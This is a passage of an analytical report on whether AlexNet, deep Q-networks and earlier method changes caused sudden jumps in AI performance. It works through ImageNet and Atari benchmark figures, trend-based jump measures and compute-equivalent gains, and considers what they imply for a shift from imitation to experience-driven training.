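# AlexNet, Deep Q-Networks and Transformers as Precedents for Sudden AI Progress After a Change of Method

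## What a paradigm switch is and how a jump is measured

Researchers often cite AlexNet, the deep Q-network and the transformer, all from the 2010s, as turning points in machine learning, the branch of artificial intelligence (AI) in which programs learn from data instead of following hand-written rules. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton built AlexNet at the University of Toronto. It beat the other entries by a wide margin in the 2012 ImageNet contest, in which programs name the objects in photographs. The deep Q-network (DQN), which the London company DeepMind presented in 2013 and in fuller form in 2015, learned to play dozens of Atari games from the screen image and the score. The transformer is a network design that Google researchers introduced in 2017 for machine translation. Nearly all large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now use it.

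People who expect AI to advance in bursts cite these episodes as precedents. How good the precedents are matters more now because some prominent researchers want to change the method again, from training on human examples to training on an AI system's own experience. If earlier changes of method brought sudden leaps in ability, the next one might too, leaving little time to prepare. But if the leaps look smaller after adjusting for earlier trends and the computing power used, the precedents support a forecast of more gradual progress.

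### From human examples to experience

Imitation training means training a model to reproduce human-made examples. A language model learns this way when it adjusts its weights, the internal numbers that determine its output, to predict the next word in text that people wrote. A program that learns to predict a Go expert's moves is also learning by imitation.

Experience-driven training means training a model on the results of its own actions. It usually works by reinforcement learning, in which the program tries something, receives a numerical reward, and becomes more likely to repeat actions that earned high rewards. For example, a Go program can learn without any record of human games by playing against itself, with a win as the reward.

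The best-known case for the switch is *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), by David Silver, who played a central part in DeepMind's Go programs, and Richard Sutton, a co-founder of modern reinforcement learning. They argue that most of the human data good enough to improve a strong system has already been used in training or soon will be. More of it would not solve the problem anyway, since it would not contain discoveries that nobody has made, such as proofs of unproved theorems. They see a similar limit in having people rate a model's answers, because a rater who judges a plan before anyone has tried it cannot give credit for a strategy whose value the rater does not see.

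Their remedy is data that improves as the system does. An agent (a system that acts as well as answers) would learn over months or years in one continuous stream, whereas today's chatbots mostly handle short, separate conversations. It would act through computers and instruments, and its rewards would come from measured outcomes, such as a user's resting heart rate for a health assistant or tensile strength for a program that designs materials. It might also come to reason in something other than human language.

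Silver and Sutton's main example is AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that reached medal standard on problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. It began with about a hundred thousand formal proofs by human mathematicians, then generated a hundred million more by interacting with a program that checks proofs. AlphaProof therefore learned first by imitation and then from experience. Silver and Sutton concede in a footnote that experience and human data "are not exact opposites", because a dog learns entirely from experience, and people are part of that experience.

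It is hard to dispute that human text is finite, but the further claim that progress from human data alone is "demonstrably slowing" comes without a measurement or a citation. The proposal is mostly about how much ability each method can eventually produce. Silver and Sutton expect abilities beyond those of any human and call the transition imminent, but they do not estimate how steeply ability would rise. They also give a reason for it to rise slowly in some areas, which is that experiments in the physical world, such as drug trials, take time.

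By 2026 Silver and Sutton had each founded a company to pursue the idea. Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*, reports that Silver's London company raised $1.1 billion in April at a valuation of $5 billion, Europe's largest-ever seed round (a start-up's first major funding), and that the company is committed to reaching superintelligence through reinforcement learning. Three of the six people who joined in September had worked with Silver on AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the video game StarCraft II. According to The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab to build AI agents*, Sutton founded Oak Lab with his former student Khurram Javed, and its long-term aim is to build an agent that has a trillion parameters and learns in real time on 20 watts of power.

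Sutton's version of the switch is more demanding. In a podcast interview, Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, he objects that a language model's weights never change while people are using it, and he calls training on synthetic (machine-generated) data "a big mistake". Javed explains that human experts still have to decide which synthetic data is good, so they remain the bottleneck. The interview was friendly: Sequoia is a venture capital firm, and Sutton mentions having talked to his hosts about investing that day. Many researchers disagree with both founders. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind pioneer David Silver departs to found AI startup* notes that some at DeepMind, and many at Anthropic and OpenAI, think language models can still improve a lot.

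Those companies already use reinforcement learning to train models that reason at length before they answer, but Silver and Sutton have a larger change in mind. *The Era of Experience Has an Unsolved Technical Alignment Problem*, a critical response to their proposal, interprets them as describing future systems in which reinforcement learning has a much more central role than it had in o3, OpenAI's 2025 reasoning model.

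### A loose label

In this report, a paradigm switch is the replacement of a field's dominant training method or model design with a different one. AlexNet, Deep Q-Networks and Transformers each fit this definition in a different way.

AlexNet was a convolutional network, a type that researchers had been using since the 1980s to read handwritten digits. It differed from earlier ones mainly in having over a million labelled photographs to learn from and graphics processors fast enough to train a large network on them. DQN combined two existing methods, Q-learning and deep neural networks. Q-learning is a reinforcement-learning procedure from 1989 that estimates how much future reward each possible action will bring, and DQN used a deep neural network to make those estimates. The transformer did introduce a new architecture. It dropped recurrence, the word-by-word processing of earlier language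 networks, and relied on attention, which lets the network weigh all the words of a passage against one another at once. But it had the same training objective as the recurrent translation systems before it, which was to predict the next word of a translation that a person had written.

None of the three replaced human examples with experience. AlexNet learned to imitate human labels and the transformer human text, as their predecessors had. DQN learned from experience, but so had earlier Atari programs. Silver and Sutton use "paradigm" in another sense, dividing the history of AI by the share of effort and computing that went into reinforcement learning. By that measure, the arrival of the transformer would not count as a switch in its own right. The choice of definition matters for any forecast because it determines the reference class (the past cases used to estimate a probability) and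 therefore the base rate (the share of those cases in which a jump occurred).

### Years ahead of trend

A jump is a one-off gain far above what the prior trend predicted, where the prior trend is the line that fits the best results before the new method appeared. The natural unit is years of ordinary progress. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), a survey of sudden advances across many technologies, uses this procedure: divide the new gain by the prior yearly gain, then subtract the years that passed while the gain was being made. In symbols,

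jump = (new record − old record) / prior yearly gain − years elapsed.

AI Impacts measures a jump by how many years early it came, judged by the earlier rate of progress. In its example, a record that has been growing by two units a year stands at 600, and five years later someone reaches 800. The gain of 200 units would have taken 100 years at the earlier rate, so the new record came 95 years early. AI Impacts calls a jump of ten to a hundred years a moderate discontinuity and anything above that a large one. It separately judges whether the earlier trend was regular enough for the new point to fall clearly outside it.

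The size of a jump is easy to calculate, but the result can depend heavily on the choices behind the calculation. On an invented benchmark, scored as the percentage of questions a program answers correctly, the record climbs two points a year, from 50% in year 0 to 60% in year 5. In year 6 a new method scores 72%. The 12-point gain equals six years of ordinary progress. Only one year has passed, so the jump is five years.

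Expressed as error rates, the same results are 42% in year 4, 40% in year 5 and 28% in year 6. The jump is still five years on the raw error. With the prior rate taken from the last two results before the switch, it is 6.3 years on the logarithm of the error, where equal steps stand for equal percentage reductions, and eight years on the reciprocal (one divided by the error). Which scale is right depends on whether one thinks that going from 42% to 40% was as hard as going from 30% to 28%, and there is no way to determine that from a benchmark table.

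The length of the record matters at least as much. Suppose the only earlier results were from years 4 and 5, and the best entry in year 4 had, by luck, scored 59% instead of 58%. The prior yearly gain would fall from two points to one, and the jump would grow from five years to eleven, past AI Impacts' ten-year line. If the results went back to year 0, the same lucky entry would hardly move the trend. AlexNet's estimate is open to this problem, because AI Impacts puts the jump below ten years on all three scales but drew the trend from only two years of contest data.

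In a long record, the measured size of a jump depends on the curve chosen for the trend. AI Impacts looked at the tonnage of the Royal Navy's largest warships from 1637 to 1876 and found eleven jumps of more than ten years when it extended the trend in the usual way, as a straight line or an exponential. With a hyperbolic curve, which steepens faster than an exponential, the same data show no jumps of that size. The SS *Great Eastern*, a huge passenger ship of the period, was about 400 years ahead of the exponential trend but 11 or 13 years ahead of the hyperbolic one.

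### Jumps and slope changes

A new method can also cause a slope change, which is a lasting change in the yearly rate of progress, with or without a jump. The table uses the invented benchmark to show a jump and a slope change separately. The third column continues the case above, in which the new method scores 72% and progress then returns to its old pace. In the fourth column, the new method arrives exactly on trend, and from then on the record rises by six points a year.

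| Year | Prior trend | Jump only | Slope change only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| 6 | 62% | 72% | 62% |
| 7 | 64% | 74% | 68% |
| 8 | 66% | 76% | 74% |
| 9 | 68% | 78% | 80% |

The slope change never produces a gain large enough to make headlines, because each yearly gain is only two years ahead of schedule at the old rate. But by year 9 it has overtaken the jump, so someone looking only for jumps would miss the more important of the two changes.

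Some technologies have jumped ahead of their trend, some have started to improve faster, and some have done both. Land speed records rose by 1.8 miles per hour a year until around the arrival of jet-propelled cars, when the rate increased to 164 miles per hour a year. AI Impacts still finds no jump of more than ten years when it fits one straight trend to all the records. The highest temperature at which materials superconduct changed in both ways. A compound discovered in 1987 was 140 years ahead of trend, and the yearly gain rose from 0.41 to 5.7 degrees at the same time.

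### Gains at equal compute

The years-ahead measure doesn't account for training compute, which is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Researchers count it in FLOP, where one FLOP is one operation. A new method is often introduced with much more compute than earlier work used, and judging the method by its raw score then credits it with gains that came from the extra compute.

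Suppose that the old method's 60% system used 10^20 FLOP, that every tenfold increase in compute adds four points, and that compute budgets had been growing tenfold every two years. That growth explains the whole prior trend of two points a year. Suppose too that the new system, which scored 72%, used 10^22 FLOP. The old method would have scored 68% with that much compute, so the new method added four points and the hundredfold larger budget added the other eight. Two of those eight were expected that year from the prior trend. The remaining six points equal three years of progress at the old rate, and the four from the method equal two years, which together make up the five-year jump.

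We can also hold the score fixed and compare how much compute each method needs to reach it. The ratio of the old method's compute to the new method's is called the compute-equivalent gain. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) formally defines the gain as f(C), where the old method reaches some performance with compute C and the new method reaches the same performance with C/f(C). In the example, the old method would need 10^23 FLOP to score 72% and the new one needs 10^22, so the gain is 10.

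Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, defines effective compute as training compute multiplied by the efficiency gain. The new system used 10^22 FLOP with a tenfold gain, so it performs as well as the old method would with 10^23 FLOP.

Gundlach and colleagues write the gain as a function of compute, f(C), rather than a single number, because it can depend on scale, as they find it does for the transformer. If each tenfold increase in compute gave the new method five points instead of the old method's four, the gain would be about 3 in a test at 10^20 FLOP and 10 at 10^22. The new method would also change the slope of progress over time, from two points a year to two and a half, for as long as compute budgets kept growing.

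This measure is hard to apply to a switch from imitation to experience for two reasons. First, an experience-driven system has to generate its own data, so a fair comparison must count the compute used for every game it plays or proof it attempts, as well as the compute used to learn from them. Second, if imitation has a ceiling, as Silver and Sutton argue, then no amount of compute lets the old method match the new one above that ceiling, and f(C) has no finite value there.

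## Image recognition contest results before and after AlexNet

AlexNet's reputation as a sudden leap rests mainly on one contest, the annual ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge, which began in 2010. The organisers gave each team about 1.2 million photographs to train its program, each labelled with one of 1,000 object categories. The programs then had to name the objects in new photographs whose labels the organisers withheld.

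The organisers ranked the entries by top-5 error, which is the share of test photographs for which none of a program's five guesses matches the label. Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014), in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, give the reason for allowing five guesses. Each photograph has only one label but may show several things, and a program looking at a strawberry next to an apple cannot know which of them the label names. In symbols,

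error = (1/N) Σᵢ minⱼ dᵢⱼ,

where N is the number of test photographs and dᵢⱼ is 0 if guess j for photograph i matches the label and 1 if it does not. The organisers also tried counting only the first guess, and tried giving partial credit for near misses such as the wrong breed of dog. All three measures put the entries in the same order.

### Hand-designed features

Before 2012, the leading programs described a picture using a procedure that people had designed. They cut the picture into many small overlapping patches and turned each patch into a short list of numbers, usually with a method called SIFT, which records the directions of the edges in the patch. They then combined these lists into one long list for the whole picture. The programs used the photographs' labels only in the last step, when a simple classifier learned how much weight to give each number.

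A team from NEC Labs and two American universities won the 2010 contest with an error of 28.2%. The Xerox Research Centre Europe came second that year with 33.6% and won in 2011 with 25.8%. Xerox combined the patches from each picture into a Fisher vector, which records how they differ from a set of typical patches. Fisher vectors remained the strongest hand-designed method, and the University of Tokyo team that came second to AlexNet in 2012 used them.

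### What AlexNet did differently

AlexNet learned every step from the raw pixels to the name of the object. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012) describes a network with 60 million adjustable weights. The first five of its eight layers were convolutional, meaning that they slid small filters across the image to detect the same pattern wherever it appeared. Training set the values of these filters, so nobody designed them by hand.

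The main difficulties in training such a large network were time and overfitting, in which a network memorises its training examples and does badly on new ones. Krizhevsky and colleagues saved time with rectified linear units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. The output of the units normally used at the time flattened out for large inputs, which slowed learning. In a test on a smaller set of pictures, a network with rectified linear units reached the same training error six times faster than one with the usual units.

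AlexNet's developers used dropout to reduce overfitting. At every training step, dropout switches off each unit in certain layers with a probability of one half, so that no unit can depend on particular others. Dropout roughly doubled the number of training steps needed. The developers also trained the network on shifted and mirrored copies of each photograph.

The team trained AlexNet on two Nvidia GTX 580s, graphics cards sold for playing video games, and training took five to six days. The network was too big for one card's memory, so they split it across both.

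| Year | Entry | Method | Top-5 error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | NEC and universities (winner) | Hand-designed features | 28.2% |
| 2011 | Xerox (winner) | Hand-designed features | 25.8% |
| 2012 | University of Tokyo (runner-up) | Hand-designed features | 26.2% |
| 2012 | AlexNet (winner) | Convolutional network | 16.4% |
| 2013 | Clarifai (winner) | Convolutional networks | 11.7% |
| 2014 | GoogLeNet (winner) | Convolutional network | 6.7% |

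A Microsoft team won in 2015 with a much deeper convolutional network. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) gives an error rate of 4.49% for a single 152-layer version. That figure comes from the validation photographs, which teams use to check their programs during development, so it is not strictly comparable with the test scores in the table.

Many accounts give AlexNet's error as 15.3%, which the team achieved by training with additional ImageNet pictures. Its best entry trained only on the contest's own photographs had an error of 16.4%. The paper's abstract compares 15.3% with the runner-up's 26.2%, a lead of 10.9 points. With the same training data for both, the lead was 9.8 points.

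AlexNet's lead was too large to be explained by luck in the choice of test photographs. Russakovsky and colleagues resampled the test set many times and found 99.9% confidence intervals of 16.0% to 16.8% for AlexNet's error rate and 25.7% to 26.7% for the runner-up's.

### How many years early?

AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* applies the years-ahead formula to these results and puts AlexNet three, four or six years ahead of trend, depending on the scale. The winning errors of 2010, 2011 and 2012 are enough to reproduce all three figures. The raw winning error fell by 2.4 percentage points from 2010 to 2011 and by 9.4 from 2011 to 2012. Dividing 9.4 by 2.4 gives 3.9 years of progress, and subtracting the one year that passed leaves 2.9.

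| Scale | Gain 2010–2011 | Gain 2011–2012 | Years of progress | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw error (points) | 2.4 | 9.4 | 3.9 | 2.9 |
| Logarithm of error (base 2) | 0.128 | 0.654 | 5.1 | 4.1 |
| Reciprocal of error | 0.0033 | 0.0222 | 6.7 | 5.7 |

AI Impacts considers the last two scales more plausible but warns that with only two earlier contests, the shape of the trend is "entirely ambiguous".

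A bigger problem than the prior trend's unknown shape is that it consists of a single yearly gain of 2.4 points, which depended on which teams entered. Only four teams entered the classification contest in 2011. Without Xerox, the lowest error rate would have been the University of Amsterdam's 31.0%, which is worse than the 2010 winner's, and there would have been no improvement to extrapolate. The estimate is also sensitive to small changes in Xerox's result. If Xerox's error rate had been 26.8% instead of 25.8%, AlexNet would have been 6.4 years ahead of the trend on the raw error and almost 12 years ahead on the reciprocal.

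The organisers also replaced 321 of the 1,000 categories in 2011 and another 90 in 2012. Russakovsky and colleagues still regard the scores as comparable because the number of categories and photographs stayed the same, but a difference of a point or so between years could easily come from the new categories.

The organisers released the labels for the 2010 test photographs, so Krizhevsky and colleagues could compare their network with older systems on the same photographs. The 2010 winner had an error rate of 28.2%, a later system using SIFT and Fisher vectors had 25.7%, and the network had 17.0%. If the Fisher-vector system counts as the 2011 record, the same arithmetic puts the network 2.5 years ahead using the raw error, 3.5 using its logarithm and 4.8 using its reciprocal. These figures are a little below those from AI Impacts.

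AlexNet's jump looks bigger when the earlier trend includes the losing entries of 2012. Without AlexNet, the winning error rate that year would have been 26.2%, so hand-designed features would have cut the error rate by two percentage points in two years, or one point a year. At that rate, AlexNet's 9.4-point improvement came 8.4 years early. Measured by the reciprocal of the error rate, it came about 15 years early, which exceeds AI Impacts' ten-year threshold.

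The estimates range from under three years to about fifteen, all from the same few contests, so I would not put much weight on any single one. AlexNet clearly came several years early, but a trend fitted to two points cannot show whether it was more or less than ten years early.

### A faster pace after 2012

The winning error rate fell by 8.5% of its value from 2010 to 2011, then by 36% in 2012, when AlexNet won, 29% in 2013 and 43% in 2014. On a logarithmic scale, GoogLeNet's improvement in 2014 was larger than AlexNet's. AlexNet's win looks like the start of several years of much faster progress as much as a single jump.

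Some of that pace came from having more people work on the problem. Twenty-four teams took part in 2013, compared with 21 in the previous three contests combined, and 36 took part in 2014. Nearly all of them used convolutional networks. AlexNet's success attracted many of these researchers, so the growth in participation was partly a result of the change of method. The contest results don't show how much of the progress came from the better method and how much from the additional researchers.

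At the new pace, programs also overtook people quickly. In an informal test of five people, AI Impacts found a median error rate of 19%. The better of two annotators who had practised on the categories had an error rate of 5.1%. AlexNet beat the 19% rate in 2012, and Microsoft's network beat the 5.1% rate in 2015.

### Forerunners on smaller pictures

The ImageNet results alone gave little warning of AlexNet, but convolutional networks trained on graphics cards were already ahead on other benchmarks. *High-Performance Neural Networks for Visual Object Classification* (Cireşan, Meier and colleagues, January 2011) reported the best published results on three of them. The error was 0.35% on MNIST (handwritten digits), 2.53% on NORB (photographed toys) and 19.51% on CIFAR-10 (tiny colour photographs in ten categories). The networks were trained with ordinary supervised learning, and deeper ones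 did better than shallow ones.

A follow-up, *Multi-column Deep Neural Networks for Image Classification*, appeared in February 2012, months before that year's contest, and added records on Chinese characters, Latin letters and traffic signs. Combining several networks cut the error by a further 30 to 40%. The paper credits graphics cards, on which carefully written code could run up to a hundred times faster than on an ordinary processor. Krizhevsky and colleagues acknowledge that their two-card design resembles one of Cireşan's.

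These forerunners weaken the claim of a sudden break in method, because deep convolutional networks on graphics cards had been beating other methods for well over a year when AlexNet appeared. There was still a jump on ImageNet. The older benchmarks had tens of thousands of small pictures, and a record on them did not guarantee that the same approach would work on a million full-sized photographs in a thousand categories. The 2012 jump came partly from applying an established line of work to a harder test.

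### Was it the method or the computing power?

AlexNet used a lot of computing power for its day. *AlexNet and Learned Image Representations*, a chapter in the online textbook Dive into Deep Learning, estimates that the training run took about 6.5 × 10^17 FLOP. The chapter says each graphics card was roughly eight times as fast as a contemporary four-core processor, on which the run would have taken well over a month. Without graphics cards, the team could hardly have tried out different designs.

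But the score did not depend very strongly on the amount of computing. When Krizhevsky and colleagues trained a network with half as many filters in most of its convolutional layers, small enough to fit on one graphics card, its top-5 error was only 1.2 points higher. If each further halving added the same amount of error, it would take about eight halvings to erase the 9.8-point lead over the runner-up. This is a crude extrapolation from one comparison, and smaller networks would probably lose more accuracy with each cut, but it suggests that a network trained with considerably less computing would still have won.

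It is harder to work out how well the older methods would have done with the same resources. Several of AlexNet's improvements, including the shifted and mirrored training pictures, were not specific to neural networks. In *Return of the Devil in the Details*, Chatfield, Simonyan and colleagues (2014) applied the same improvements to Fisher vectors and compared the two approaches on PASCAL VOC 2007, an older benchmark with about 10,000 pictures and 20 kinds of object. The benchmark scores programs by mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and rises as a program ranks the pictures that contain an object above those that don't.

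The extra pictures raised the Fisher vectors' score by about three points, about as much as they raised the networks' scores. Doubling the number of typical patches added another point. With every improvement included, Fisher vectors scored 68.0, compared with 77.4 for a network similar to AlexNet and 79.9 for a somewhat larger one. The borrowed techniques therefore explain a few points of the difference but leave most of it unexplained.

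The comparison somewhat favours the networks, because they had first learned their features from ImageNet's 1.2 million labelled photographs, while the Fisher-vector system had only the labels in the small PASCAL training set. In the ImageNet contest itself, both kinds of system had the same labelled photographs, and the networks still won easily.

Hand-designed features were also slow to compute. Chatfield and colleagues needed about 120 seconds on one processor core to compute the best Fisher vector for a picture, against 2.4 seconds for the features from a network. The networks took between five days and three weeks to train on a newer card, but the method can use more training to produce better features. A Fisher vector has a fixed recipe, so extra computing can only make it longer or allow it to use more pictures. The small gains from doing both suggest that the old approach would have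 needed far more computing to reach AlexNet's score, if it could have reached it at all.

The older benchmark also offers a rough check on the timing. Chatfield and colleagues report that its scores rose from 54.5 in 2008 to 61.7 in 2010, both with hand-designed features, then to 73.4 with convolutional networks in late 2013 and 82.4 in 2014. Had scores kept rising at the earlier rate of 3.6 points a year, they would have reached the 2013 level at almost the same time and the 2014 level less than two years later than they did. This trend, too, is drawn through only two points, one laboratory selected the methods, and a three-year gap between results can hide a jump. Even so, it is a reminder that the size of AlexNet's lead depended partly on ImageNet, which was large enough for a method that learns its own features to do well.

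### The 44-fold fall in compute

Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, found that the compute needed to match AlexNet fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, halving about every 16 months. Discussions of AlexNet often cite this figure.

"Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks" compares how much training compute AlexNet and later networks needed to reach the same accuracy. The target was a top-5 error of 20.9%, which a retrained copy of AlexNet achieved and which is easier to reach than the contest score. The paper calculates each network's compute by multiplying the FLOP per picture by the number of pictures in the training set and the number of passes needed to reach the target. GoogLeNet needed 4.3 times less compute than AlexNet, MobileNet 11 times less, two versions of ShuffleNet 21 and 25 times less, and EfficientNet 44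 times less. The source of the savings varied by network. GoogLeNet, for example, used more than twice as much compute per pass as AlexNet but needed only an eleventh as many passes.

The exact figure depends on how the runs are set up. AlexNet had almost reached its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 training passes, and if its designers had stopped there, the fall would have been 30-fold. Adjusting the size of the training steps more smoothly often changed the measured efficiency of the later networks by a factor of two to four.

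Whatever its exact size, the figure measures progress after AlexNet. AlexNet is the baseline, with its efficiency set to 1, and all the other networks in the comparison are later convolutional networks. Measuring AlexNet's own compute-equivalent gain would require scaling up the hand-designed systems of 2011 until they matched it. Hernandez and Brown considered this but did not attempt it because it was less tractable. They believe the gain was significant, and they suggest that the first appearance of a new ability may often be equivalent to at least a 100-fold increase in compute. They support this guess with examples, such as how much compute a scaled-up DQN might need to play Go, but they did not measure the gain for AlexNet.

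In Hernandez and Brown's series, efficiency kept improving in moderate steps for seven years after AlexNet, and no later network improved on its predecessor by as much as GoogLeNet had on AlexNet. A later estimate is faster but much less certain. In *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2022) fitted a statistical model to ImageNet results and estimated that better algorithms halved the compute required every nine months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4 to 25 months. That range includes Hernandez and Brown's figure of 16 months. Because their series begins with AlexNet, it provides no earlier rate for comparison, so the evidence that progress sped up in 2012 still comes from the contest scores.

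## Atari game scores before and after deep Q-networks

About a year after AlexNet won the ImageNet contest, DeepMind trained a convolutional network called DQN to play games for the Atari 2600, a home video console from the 1970s and 1980s. DQN is a precedent in two ways. It replaced hand-designed descriptions of the screen with learned ones, much as AlexNet had done for photographs. It is also a case of experience-driven training, because it learned from the game score alone, without records of human play.

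Earlier Atari programs also learned from the game score, so comparing scores before and after DQN measures the effect of a new kind of network. The comparison can't show what happens when a field moves from learning from human examples to learning from experience.

### Q-learning

In Q-learning, Q(s, a) estimates the total reward a player can expect after taking action a in situation s and then playing as well as possible. Later rewards count for less, because each step of delay multiplies them by a discount factor γ slightly below 1.

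The program starts with arbitrary estimates. At each step it usually takes the action with the highest estimate, but sometimes it acts at random to find out whether something else works better. It then receives a reward r and sees the next situation, s′. The reward plus the discounted value of the best action in s′ gives a target, and the program moves its old estimate a fraction α of the way towards it:

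Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)].

Suppose the program's estimate for moving left is 5. It moves left, scores one point, and reaches a screen where its highest estimate for any move is 6. If the discount factor γ is 0.9, the target is 1 + 0.9 × 6 = 6.4. If the learning rate α is 0.1, the estimate for moving left rises from 5 to 5.14. Over many games, these updates also raise the estimates for the earlier moves that led to scoring.

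### What DQN added

The simplest form of Q-learning keeps a table with an estimate for every combination of situation and action. Atari games have far too many possible screens for that, so a program needs a formula that also gives sensible estimates for screens it has never seen. Most researchers used a weighted sum of hand-designed features, because neural networks could make the estimates unstable.

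TD-Gammon, a program from the early 1990s, was a famous exception. It used a small neural network and learned to play backgammon at a superhuman level by playing against itself. But according to *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013), the same approach did less well in chess, Go and checkers, and many researchers concluded that it only worked for backgammon.

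DQN's convolutional network took in the last four frames so that it could detect movement. Each frame was shrunk to 84 × 84 grey pixels. The network produced one Q estimate for each joystick action. To stabilise training, DQN stored its recent experience (the last million frames, in the 2013 version) and learned from random samples of it. Without this replay, a program learns from long runs of nearly identical frames, and its current behaviour determines its next training examples. If it mostly moves left, for example, most of its new examples come from the left side of the screen.

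The fuller version of 2015, which Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, in *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning*, describe, added a target network. In ordinary Q-learning, changing an estimate also changes the targets for other estimates, so the network chases a moving target. DQN computed its targets with an older copy of the network, which it updated only periodically. Training minimised the average of

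[r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′; θ⁻) − Q(s, a; θ)]²

over the sampled experiences, where θ stands for the network's current weights and θ⁻ for those of the older copy.

Replay dates from at least 1993, and neural fitted Q-learning had already trained neural networks on Q-learning targets before DQN. That method retrained its network from scratch hundreds of times, which made it too slow for large networks. DQN worked because it combined replay with a neural network trained on Q-learning targets. According to Google Research's *From Pixels to Actions*, performance fell severely when the developers switched replay off.

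### Scores on seven games, then on 49

Atari games count points in very different ways, so researchers usually convert the results to a human-normalised score:

100 × (program's score − random score) / (human score − random score).

Random play gets 0% and the human tester gets 100%. The table applies this formula to the raw scores that Mnih and colleagues published in 2013. Each earlier score is the better result from two learners that used hand-designed features, and each human score is an expert's median after about two hours of play on that game.

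| Game | Random | Best earlier learner | DQN | Human | Earlier learner, normalised | DQN, normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 1.2 | 6 | 168 | 31 | 16% | 560% |
| Pong | −20.4 | −17 | 20 | −3 | 20% | 232% |
| Enduro | 0 | 159 | 470 | 368 | 43% | 128% |
| Beam Rider | 354 | 1,743 | 4,092 | 7,456 | 20% | 53% |
| Space Invaders | 179 | 271 | 581 | 3,690 | 3% | 11% |
| Q*bert | 157 | 960 | 1,952 | 18,900 | 4% | 10% |
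| Seaquest | 110 | 723 | 1,705 | 28,010 | 2% | 6% |

DQN beat both earlier reinforcement learning methods on all seven games and the human expert on three. The paper's abstract reports only six wins over previous approaches, because a program that evolved its networks by trial and selection had a higher best score than DQN on Space Invaders.

Pong shows how the normalised score can mislead. The raw score is the difference in points between the two sides, and a game ends when one side reaches 21. A normalised score of 100% means matching the human tester, who lost to the console by three points, so DQN's 232% does not mean it played more than twice as well as a person. If the tester had won by ten points, the same DQN would have scored 133%. With the tester's actual result, no program could score above 238%, because nobody can win by more than 21 points.

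Averages across games can also mislead. DQN's median normalised score on the seven games is 53%, below human level, but its mean is 143% because Breakout alone contributes more than half of the total.

In 2015, Mnih and colleagues tested DQN on 49 games. It beat the best earlier learning methods on 43 of them and reached more than 75% of a professional games tester's normalised score on 29 of the 49. They treated 75% as broadly comparable to human play, which is the basis for the claim of "human-level control". DQN trained on 200 million frames of each game, or about 39 days of play at the console's normal speed.

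### A benchmark with almost no history

The benchmark's record of scores went back only about 17 months when DQN appeared in December 2013. *The Arcade Learning Environment* introduced the benchmark in a July 2012 preprint, along with scores for several learning and planning programs, and the journal version came out in 2013. The stronger of the two earlier learners in the table also dates from 2012.

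To measure a jump in years of progress, we need to know the yearly gain before it, and two results from the same year don't provide that. Suppose the two earlier learners had come a year apart, and DQN a year after the second. On raw scores, DQN would then be about two years ahead of trend on Q*bert and about 200 years ahead on Breakout, where the earlier record had risen only from 5.2 to 6 points. On Space Invaders, the second learner scored slightly lower than the first, so there would be no upward trend to compare with. I don't think any figure for the size of DQN's jump deserves much confidence.

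A short record also means few people had tried to do well on the benchmark. The first scores may have been low because the older methods were poor, or because nobody had yet put much work into improving them. Later experiments give some idea of which explanation is right.

### A linear learner with better features

In *State of the Art Control of Atari Games Using Shallow Reinforcement Learning* (2015), Liang, Machado and colleagues went back to the older approach, a weighted sum of hand-designed features, and improved the features. Earlier features mostly recorded which colours appeared in which parts of the screen. The researchers first added features for the positions of colours relative to one another, such as a yellow patch just below a red one. They then added comparisons between the current screen and the one five frames earlier, to capture movement. Finally, they grouped nearby pixels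 of the same colour into blobs, as a crude way of finding objects.

After the same 5,000 training games, the feature set from the first step alone beat the best of four older sets on 41 of 53 games. In Pong, it won by about five points, while the older sets lost by about 19. The finished program, trained for as many frames as DQN, won at Pong by 20.

Liang and colleagues ran their program 24 times on each of DQN's 49 games and compared the runs with DQN's single published run.

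| Result on 49 games | Linear learner, middle run | Linear learner, best run | DQN, single run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games with a higher score than DQN | 21 | 32 | – |
| Games at 75% of the human score or better | 20 | 34 | 29 |

The middle run is the fairer comparison, since picking the best of 24 runs after the fact favours the linear learner. By that measure DQN was slightly ahead, and Liang and colleagues judge their linear learner likely to be slightly worse overall. The linear learner ran faster, making between 56 and 300 decisions a second on the same ordinary processor, compared with about five for DQN.

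DQN's published scores may also be somewhat inflated. Its developers tested the network at regular intervals during training and reported the best version's scores, which can hide a later collapse in performance. They gave DQN some information about each game that earlier programs hadn't used, including which joystick actions had distinct effects and when the player lost a life. DQN also trained on far more data than the earlier programs.

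The linear learner came after DQN, however, and Liang and colleagues took the ideas for its features from the structure of DQN's network, so it can't count as part of the prior trend. It does show that much of the improvement was possible without a deep network, and that the old approach could achieve scores well above those of 2012. DQN's advantage was that nobody had to work out the right features first. DQN also scored far higher on some games, including Breakout and Star Gunner, but the linear learner scored several times higher than DQN on others, such as Gravitar and Frostbite.

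### The same network, trained by imitation

Planning programs scored much higher than DQN on Atari games by trying out thousands of possible futures before each move. But they needed access to the console's internal memory, which human players can't see, and they took seconds to choose a move in games that run at 60 frames a second.

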